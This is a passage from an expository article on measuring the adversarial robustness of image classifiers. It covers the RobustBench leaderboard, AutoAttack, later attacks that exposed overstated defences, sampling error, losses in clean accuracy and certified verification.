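Using equal settings makes the comparison fair if the cuts weaken the attack equally on both sides, but there is reason to doubt that they do. The new layer provisionally assigns each image to a class before making its final decision, so its output can jump when the provisional class changes. Wang recognised that this obstructs gradient attacks, and therefore also tested the defended model with adversarial examples made for two easier stand-ins, the network with its original final layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and ran Square Attack on the defended model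 directly. But an attack through stand-ins may need more steps than a direct one. The estimate of 0.5 points is based on full-length results for the original networks, and nobody has published such results for the new layer.

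## The RobustBench leaderboard (late 2020 to 2026)

Test results are hard to compare when researchers shorten AutoAttack in different ways. In late 2020, Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard on which every model is tested with the full attack at a fixed perturbation budget. It replaced an earlier list of AutoAttack results. Anyone can download the weights of most listed models and try new attacks on them.

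### Which models may enter

A fixed attack can badly overestimate the robustness of a model that gets in its way. Croce and colleagues therefore accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. The rounding defence described earlier fails this condition. Attacks that need no gradient are usually weaker, and BPDA requires someone to choose a suitable replacement function for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
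- It must give the same answer every time it receives the same image. Random choices make gradients noisy, and averaging them with EOT isn't always enough. If the answer varies between runs, robust accuracy also needs a different definition.
- It must not run an optimisation in order to classify an image. Defense-GAN does this when it searches for the generated image closest to its input. Computing a gradient through such a search is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually have to combine several hand-made objectives instead.

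These conditions exclude some defences that might be robust, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard. They decided that reliable figures mattered more than accepting every kind of defence. They intend to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds.

The leaderboard sets one budget for each dataset and norm, so designers can't choose one that suits their model. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, but seven entries are marked as using 0.031, about 7.9/255.

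Designers must also have a public paper and hand over the trained weights, though they don't have to make the weights public. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. This is a sensible precaution, because Croce and Hein had found a lower accuracy than the published one for 48 of 49 models. Croce and colleagues may temporarily list a model based on its designers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the designers never send the weights.

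### The Square Attack warning and the best-known figure

k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, meets all three conditions and still misled AutoAttack. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for more than 10 points of the drop after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This is the second of the 2018 warning signs, a black-box attack that beats white-box ones. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

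This case led to a warning in AutoAttack, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images out of 10,000) beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. In April 2026, the RobustBench table for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 listed 98 defended models. Only two had the warning, while 31 older ones had "unknown" in that column. The absence of a warning is weak evidence of a good test, since a model may resist both the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack and still have adversarial examples.

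A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the model, which is the tightest available upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. The leaderboard ranks models by this figure. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, partly to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

The best-known figure was lower than AutoAttack's for 16 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models. For 11 of these, the difference was at most 0.13 points and came from the designers' own tests, which combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted. The other five differences were larger.

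### Reading one entry

The top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024).

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | Position by best-known robust accuracy |
| Method | Title of the paper, with a note about 300 million synthetic images | Source of the model and anything unusual about it |
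| Standard accuracy | 93.68% | Clean accuracy, or 9,368 of 10,000 test images |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 73.71% | Images that survived all four attacks |
| Best known robust accuracy | 73.71% | No listed attack has done better than AutoAttack |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | × | Square Attack did not trigger the warning |
| Extra data | × | No added photographs in training |
| Architecture | WideResNet-94-16 | A network with 94 layers, 16 times as wide as the basic design |
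| Venue | ICML 2024 | Conference that accepted the paper |

AutoAttack fooled this network on 1,997 of the images it had classified correctly, about one in five. The second entry, MeanSparse, has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack (75.28%) and no warning, but it ranks lower because an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

The network has an × under "extra data" even though its designers added 300 million synthetic pictures to its training data, 6,000 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Most entries that add only synthetic pictures have an × there, presumably because a generator can learn to make pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set without any new photographs.

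### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

Four other groups set records between 2020 and 2023. Gowal and colleagues led in 2020 with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021 with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues took the lead with *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, followed by Peng and colleagues with *Robust Principles*. These are the main steps at a budget of 8/255, with figures from RobustBench:

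| Model | Year | Clean | Best-known robust accuracy | WideResNet | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 34-10 | None |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 28-10 | Photographs |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 70-16 | Photographs |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 70-16 | Photographs |
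| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The table leaves out some smaller improvements, such as a 2020 model with 60.04% robust accuracy. All seven models in the table use some form of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in seven years, and clean accuracy also rose.

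The models differ in several ways, so the record alone doesn't separate the effects of data and network size. Other entries help separate them because they use the same two networks with different training images. One pair comes from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a second paper by Gowal and colleagues, published in 2021.

| Added training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
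|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| Photographs (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic for the smaller network, 50 million for the larger (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The best-controlled comparison is between the two results from 2020, which come from the same group and use the same network design. Adding photographs to the training data raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8 points, from 85.29% to 91.10%. Croce and colleagues also concluded that extra data reduces the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

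The networks in the last row used fewer synthetic images than the 100 million in the row above, yet scored about four points higher. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute their gains to a better image generator, although their training may have differed in other ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes image quality as a significant influence on robustness, and says better synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient.

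The larger network scored between 2.7 and 3.5 points higher than the smaller one in every row where both appear. But size helped Gowal and colleagues much less in 2020 when they trained without added images. Their WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14%, only 0.32 points more than a WideResNet-34-20, which has half as many layers but is wider. Rebuffi and colleagues gained only 0.38 points by going from 70 layers to 106 with one million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues gained 2.12 points by going from a WideResNet-82-8 to a 94-16 with 300 million. Larger networks therefore seem to need more data before their size improves accuracy much, a relationship that Bartoldson and colleagues studied through scaling laws.

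Some improvements came mostly from other changes. Rebuffi and colleagues kept the 2020 record's network design and its use of extra photographs, but changed how they varied the training images. Peng and colleagues kept the 50 million synthetic images and rearranged the network.

### Higher figures since 2024

The official record was still 73.71% in April 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) had reported a higher accuracy under AutoAttack in June. Its best model adds random noise to each image and then smooths it 100 times with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by mainly averaging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. An adversarially trained WideResNet-82-12 classifies the result.

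| Network and number of filter passes at test time | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, 50 passes | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 80 passes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12, 100 passes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The 74.32% is 0.6 points above the official record. But the noise makes the model random, so the model can't enter the leaderboard and standard AutoAttack isn't the right test for it. An attack that averages the gradients over the noise gives 73.00%, a tighter upper bound that is 0.7 points below the record.

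Some of the gain may still come from gradient masking. When Stalder and colleagues used an attack that computes its examples through the filter but without the noise, most of the extra advantage at large budgets disappeared. They suspect that the filter hides useful gradients. Their model still did better than the same network without the preprocessor, so they argue that part of the gain is real. The result is impressive for a model trained with about 35% of the computation used for the record model, but it doesn't set a new record.

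### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

According to RobustBench, the leader on CIFAR-100 in April 2026 was another network by Wang, Pang and colleagues, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. It had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. The attack budget is the same as for CIFAR-10, but the classifier has to choose among 100 classes, and the best robust accuracy is 31 points lower.

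MIMIR ranks first on the ImageNet list that Croce and colleagues provided with their software in May 2026, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. It uses Swin-L, a large vision transformer, as does the second-place model by Liu and colleagues (2023), which has 59.56% robust accuracy. The best entry from 2019, a ResNet-50, has 29.22%. The ImageNet scores are higher than those for CIFAR-100 partly because the perturbation budget is half as large, so they don't show that ImageNet is easier to defend.

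### Sampling error

Besides any adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, the choice of test images adds an error to every score. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the usual size of this error is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For the CIFAR-10 record, $p = 0.7371$ and $n = 10{,}000$, so the standard error is 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about ±0.9 points, which gives 72.8% to 74.6%. This range is for accuracy under AutoAttack on similar photographs, and the true robust accuracy may be below 72.8%.

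ImageNet scores are less precise because the leaderboard uses only 5,000 images. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust models, uses the same 5,000. An accuracy of 59.68% on these images has a margin of error of ±1.4 points.

A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows how large the sampling error can be with few images. It runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images and measures 52% accuracy for the model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images, the model's accuracy is 59.53%. The weaker attack produced a lower score because those 50 images happened to be harder than average for this model. With 50 images, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points.

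### Comparing two models on the same images

The margin of error for a single score is too wide for comparing two models on a leaderboard, because both are tested on the same images. An unusually hard set of images lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference depends only on the images that one model classifies correctly under attack and the other doesn't.

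Suppose that $b$ images survive only on the first model and $c$ only on the second. The first model then leads by $b - c$ images, and when that lead is small compared with the test set, its 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{b + c} \ \text{ images}.$$

Peng and colleagues' record beat the previous one by 0.38 points, or 38 images. If the two models had been tested on separate random sets of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would have been about ±1.26 points. On a shared set, the margin would fall to ±48 images, or 0.48 points, if the models disagreed on 600 images, with 319 classified correctly under attack only by the newer model and 281 only by the older.

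That margin is much smaller, but it is still larger than the lead of 38 images. The lead would exceed sampling error only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 375 images. The leaderboard gives only totals, so finding the number of disagreements requires downloading both models and comparing their results image by image. The other gains in the record table were larger, and all except the 0.69-point gain by Rebuffi and colleagues exceed even the margin for separate test sets.

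The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. That lead would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than ten images that one model classified correctly and the other did not. Two separately trained networks almost certainly differ on more images than that, so the two models are effectively tied for first place.

Sampling error also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. The leaderboard usually tests one trained copy of each model, and another run of the same method may score differently. Stalder and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images and measured 64.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the comparable network by Wang, Pang and colleagues has 67.31%. Stalder and colleagues reported such gaps even with the same training settings and could not explain them, though they had combined code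 from several papers. The difference of almost three points is larger than some of the gains between successive records. It may be due more to the code than to chance, but it is a reason not to credit a small gain to a new idea after one training run.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary one. To measure this difference, Bunzel examined 186 models on four of the leaderboards, subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary network from that of the robust one. To limit the effect of network design, Bunzel looked for published results for ordinary networks with the same architecture. Bunzel found exact matches for 90 models, used a related architecture for another 94, and found no match for the remaining two.

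| Leaderboard | Robust models | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The averages for matched architectures therefore range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, or from 4.0 to 14.0 with exact matches only. The approximate matches can be loose. For example, Bunzel compares the WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8 that has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

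Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many robust networks were trained on millions of added images, while the published baselines for the CIFAR networks come from ordinary training. The added images raise clean accuracy, so the comparison can understate how much of it adversarial training loses. The measured loss also depends on the choice of baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists 94.78%.

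The averages also include defences that failed. Four CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% have robust accuracies below 1.4%. Because they lost little clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, including them understates how much clean accuracy a working defence loses on average. At the low end of clean accuracy, a small network trained so that its robustness could be proved scores 44.73%.

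The gap in clean accuracy is wider when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model instead of one with the same architecture. A company choosing a classifier might care more about this comparison. Bunzel found that the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each leaderboard were, on average, less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model by 5.9 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 21.2 points for CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points for ImageNet.

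Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover much of this loss. One such combination, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, 7.9 points more than the leader. Its best-known robust accuracy is 41.80%, only 0.9 points below the leader's. The drawback is that every image has to pass through two large networks.

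## How far the true figure can lie below AutoAttack's (2020–2026)

RobustBench scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack can lower them. A proof that certain images have no adversarial examples can give a lower bound. Stronger attacks have found almost nothing that AutoAttack missed on ordinary adversarially trained models, but they have cut its figure by more than half on some other defences.

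### Leaderboard entries that later attacks lowered

In April 2026, five entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had a best-known accuracy well below AutoAttack's. Three defences account for four of these entries, with these figures from RobustBench:

| Defence | Base network | AutoAttack | Best known | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | – | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 runs of Square Attack |
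| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples made for the base network |
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, on the network of Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |

(The fifth entry is MixedNUTS, whose designers lowered their own figure from 70.08% to 69.71% with another attack.)

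Square Attack doesn't need the gradients that k-Winners-Take-All disrupts, but it keeps a random square only if it lowers the margin, so a run can easily get stuck on a surface with so many jumps. A new run starts from different stripes and may get further. Thirty runs of the usual length use up to 150,000 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. Even 7.40% may be far too high, since RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that left 0.16% accuracy on a different network with the same defence.

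The neural ODE defence comes from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by Kang and colleagues. They remove the last layer of a robust network and use the features it computes as the starting point of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which a numerical solver integrates over a fixed time. Training gives each class its own stable resting point, far from the others, so that a small disturbance to the features should die away before they reach the final layer.

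The solver makes the defence hard to attack directly, but an attacker can make adversarial examples for the base network and try them on the full model. Kang and colleagues did this with AutoAttack and reported 57.76% accuracy for the full model, compared with 53.69% for the base network. The base network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

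In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues found a simple mistake in this test. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails to fool the network or when the network was already wrong. The TRADES network misclassifies about 15% of clean images and withstands AutoAttack on about 54%, so roughly two thirds of the supposedly attacked images were the original photographs.

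Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD on every image, with three different losses, and kept the changed pictures even when the base network still classified them correctly. A picture that almost fools one network may fool a similar one. These are the results for 1,000 images:

| Limit | Base network under AutoAttack | Neural ODE, AutoAttack's images | Neural ODE, Auto-PGD's images |
|---|---|---|---|
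| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The apparent gain of seven points became a loss of one or two. The leaderboard entry adds the same kind of layer to a stronger network by Rebuffi and colleagues. Combining AutoAttack with the same kind of transferred images lowered the entry's accuracy under attack by 7.08 points. Kang and colleagues had suggested that ODEs might mask gradients and that transferred examples might weaken the defence. Their transfer test used FGSM and PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-18, and they were reassured that their network still did better than other ODE networks.

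### How MeanSparse lost first place

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a finished, adversarially trained network and insert a filter in front of its activation functions, such as ReLU. For each channel (one type of feature that the network computes across the image), they measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. The filter then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

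$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \leq \alpha\sigma, \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the filter changes an input of 2.15 to 2 but leaves 2.25 unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean carry little information about the class because they are the most common, though an attacker can still exploit them. When they tested the filter on Bartoldson and colleagues' network, clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.57.

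Inside the band around the mean, the filter's output is constant, so its slope is zero, as in the rounding defence. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients, and they tested a smaller network with Square Attack and a modified version of PGD. The modified version penalised changes to features inside the band and was intended to find perturbations that the filter couldn't block.

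| Attack on a ResNet-18 | No filter | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| PGD with the penalty, best version | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |

Accuracy rose with the filter under all three attacks, and Amini and colleagues concluded that much of the gain was real. But the penalty steers the search away from the blocked features without restoring their gradients, so the attack still has no gradient information about which of them it would help to push out of the band. The Square Attack result is also weak evidence because that attack was already much weaker than PGD on the unfiltered network. Its figures are therefore loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they can rise even if robust accuracy doesn't.

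BPDA supplies the missing gradients by giving the filter a usable slope on the backward pass. Auto-PGD then brought the accuracy of both MeanSparse entries below that of their base networks, by 0.61 and 2.13 points, and the larger model lost first place. These results remove the evidence that the filter helps, but they don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because the base figures are upper bounds too.

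AutoAttack's warning didn't detect this because Square Attack found little that the gradient-based attacks had missed. The warning appears only for k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE.

### Ordinary adversarially trained models

Extra attacks make far less difference to networks that rely on adversarial training alone. MultiTargeted runs a separate gradient attack towards each wrong class. On 11 leaderboard models whose designers added it to AutoAttack, it lowered the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points on average, or about five images in 10,000.

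CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leave more room for improvement, because AutoAttack aims only at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and these aren't necessarily the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose targets by estimated distance instead:

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_2} .$$

The numerator is how far the logit of class $j$ is below that of the correct class $y$, and the denominator is how fast the best small change to the image can close that gap. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5. Class A has a logit of 4 and its gap closes at a rate of 1, so its distance is 1. Class B has a logit of 2, but its gap closes at a rate of 6, so its distance is 0.5, which makes it the better target. For a linear model, this rule always identifies the class that needs the smallest ℓ2 change.

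MALT computes this distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD towards the nearest nine. In two of the ImageNet examples that AutoAttack missed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

| Dataset | Models tested | Reduction below AutoAttack's figure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points (0 to 7 images of 10,000) |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points (1 to 3 images of 5,000) |

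MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had, although it uses neither FAB nor Square Attack. It needs about 1,900 forward and backward passes for an image it fails to break, compared with AutoAttack's 9,700, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 its choice of targets can't help, because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes.

These small reductions suggest that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient attacks can do on such models. They are weaker evidence about robust accuracy itself, because MultiTargeted and MALT search by increasing a loss in much the same way as AutoAttack, so all three could miss the same adversarial examples.

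### Extra classes that absorb the attack

A defence can also mislead AutoAttack when its gradients work well. In 2024 Wang, Liu and colleagues published DUCAT, which gives a classifier a second, "dummy" output for every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The network is trained to output "cat" for a clean photograph of a cat and "dummy cat" for an attacked one. When the network is in use, a final step turns "dummy cat" back into "cat".

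An ordinary attack tries to push some other logit above that of the correct class, and the dummy is the easiest one to raise. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 1 for dog, which is the strongest of the remaining outputs. An attack changes them to 2, 4 and 1. The usual margin, the cat logit minus the highest other logit, falls from 1 to −2, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the final answer is still "cat". With $K$ real classes, and the dummy for class $y$ numbered $y + K$, the margin that decides the answer is

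$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i ,$$

which has risen from 2 to 3. The attack has moved the image further from an error.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, repaired the objective. Their attack raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its dummy:

$$w\, L(x, y) + (1 - w)\, L(x, y + K), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

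Both losses use rescaled logits to avoid rounding errors. The weight $w$ shifts the attack towards whichever of the two outputs is higher. With $c = 2$, close to the best value found for one of the models, the correct class gets 88% of the weight at the start of the example. If the dummy's logit then rises to 4 while the cat's falls to 2, the dummy gets 98%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues tested three versions of DUCAT on each dataset, all at a budget of 8/255. MART and Consistency-AT are variants of adversarial training.

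| Dataset and training method | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
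| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first model, the new attack beat AutoAttack's final result by its third step. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for that model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer attack, but the drop is about 30 points in both sets of figures.

The PGD-trained DUCAT model has about five points more clean accuracy than an ordinary PGD-trained ResNet-18, but at least 18 points less accuracy under attack. The ordinary model, from the experiments of Amini and colleagues, had 83.59% clean accuracy and 47.77% accuracy under Auto-PGD. Both models are ResNet-18s, but they come from different research groups, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

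DUCAT is deterministic, has useful gradients and runs no optimisation when it classifies an image, so RobustBench's entry conditions wouldn't exclude it. AutoAttack fails against it because the attack's objective no longer matches the model's decision. This was the most common fault Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 when they repaired other designers' attacks.

### Defences that clean the image first

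Other defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that carry out extra computation on each image, usually an optimisation. RobustBench excludes such optimisation and AutoAttack wasn't designed for it, but some of the defences' designers had quoted AutoAttack figures. The table shows five of the nine, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most of the re-tests used 1,000 images.

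| Defence | What it does to the image | Running time | Reported | Re-test | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Makes the network answer consistently for two altered copies | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | Restores relations between features that attacks tend to disturb | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
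| Hwang and colleagues | Lowers the score of a detector of attacks | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Raises the network's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

All nine scored lower than their designers had reported. Four of them, including the neural ODE, did worse than the robust network they were meant to improve.

The defence by Alfarra and colleagues makes a network more confident in the answer it has already chosen. This doesn't change the answer, apart from rare rounding effects, so it can't add robustness. But it flattens the loss, which hinders both gradient attacks and attacks that use the logits. Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% accuracy with and without the defence. Examples made with Auto-PGD for the base network lowered both figures to 63.7%.

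Yoon and colleagues' defence is an early relative of the diffusion models that now generate images. It adds random noise to a picture, removes the noise in ten steps, repeats this ten times and averages the resulting predictions. Yoon and colleagues attacked it with PGD, using BPDA to treat the cleaning process as if it did nothing. But the process consists of ordinary network computations, so an attacker can compute its real gradient. Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran only ten steps of Auto-PGD with that gradient, averaged over 200 random draws at each step, and cut accuracy by more than half.

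Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, describe generative models, typically diffusion models, as the most widely used tools for cleaning images. A well-known diffusion-based example is DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022). An attacker faces the same two obstacles with DiffPure as with Yoon and colleagues' defence, random noise and a long chain of computations, but the failure of that defence doesn't show how robust DiffPure is. Dou and colleagues report record results on four datasets for their own method. Because it optimises each image before classifying it, it is among the defences for which a plain AutoAttack score is least informative.

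### Proving that an image is safe

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer for one particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof, and it gives a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A certificate is also easier to refute than an ordinary robustness score. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that one adversarial example inside the certified region contradicts a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 70% already allows for many failures.

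The simplest way to obtain certificates is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range that each input value can take, and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wx + b$, and its inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, then its outputs have

$$\text{midpoints } W\mu + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\, r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of its range with zero. If the margin is positive at the bottom of its final range, the image is safe.

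Suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU units:

$$A = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 0.7), \qquad B = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 0.9), \qquad \text{margin} = A - B - 0.05 .$$

For the image $(0.6, 0.4)$ and a budget of 0.1, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Original value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $A$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $B$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
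| Margin | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

Interval bounds give a lowest margin of −0.25, so they can't certify the image. The true lowest margin is 0.05, so the image is safe. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of $A$ with the highest value of $B$, and no input produces both. $A$ is lowest when $x_1 + x_2$ is small, and $B$ is highest when $x_1 + x_2$ is large.

With a budget of 0.02, the lower bound is 0.07, so the proof succeeds. For this image, interval bounds can prove the model correct for budgets below 0.0375, although it is correct for every budget below 0.125.

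### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound verification can close this gap. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that may be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. In the example, $A$ is always on, so only $B$ needs splitting:

- If $B$ is off, its value is 0. $A$ is at least 0.1, so the margin is at least $0.1 - 0 - 0.05 = 0.05$.
- If $B$ is on, the inputs cancel, and the margin is $(x_1 + x_2 - 0.7) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.9) - 0.05 = 0.15$.

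The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier repeats the split wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. Once it has fixed every unit in a branch, solving a linear program gives either a proof or an adversarial example for that branch.

Given unlimited time, the method would determine whether each image can be attacked successfully. But each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier normally stops at a time limit and counts unresolved images as uncertified. An image can therefore be uncertified because the network fails on it or because time ran out, and the timeouts can push certified accuracy below robust accuracy. Verification also still requires powerful hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 graphics processors and two terabytes of memory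 in each node for its CIFAR-10 verification.

### Where the two bounds nearly meet

Proofs work much better on networks trained to make them easy. CROWN-IBP, for example, trains a network on its worst possible loss according to interval bounds and tighter linear ones, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. The two bounds nearly meet for the MNIST model from Croce and Hein's re-test, and also for a CIFAR-10 model trained for certification:

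| Model | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Proved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% | 0.64 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.40 points |

On the CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 test images. The number may be lower, because some of the images not proved safe could still be safe.

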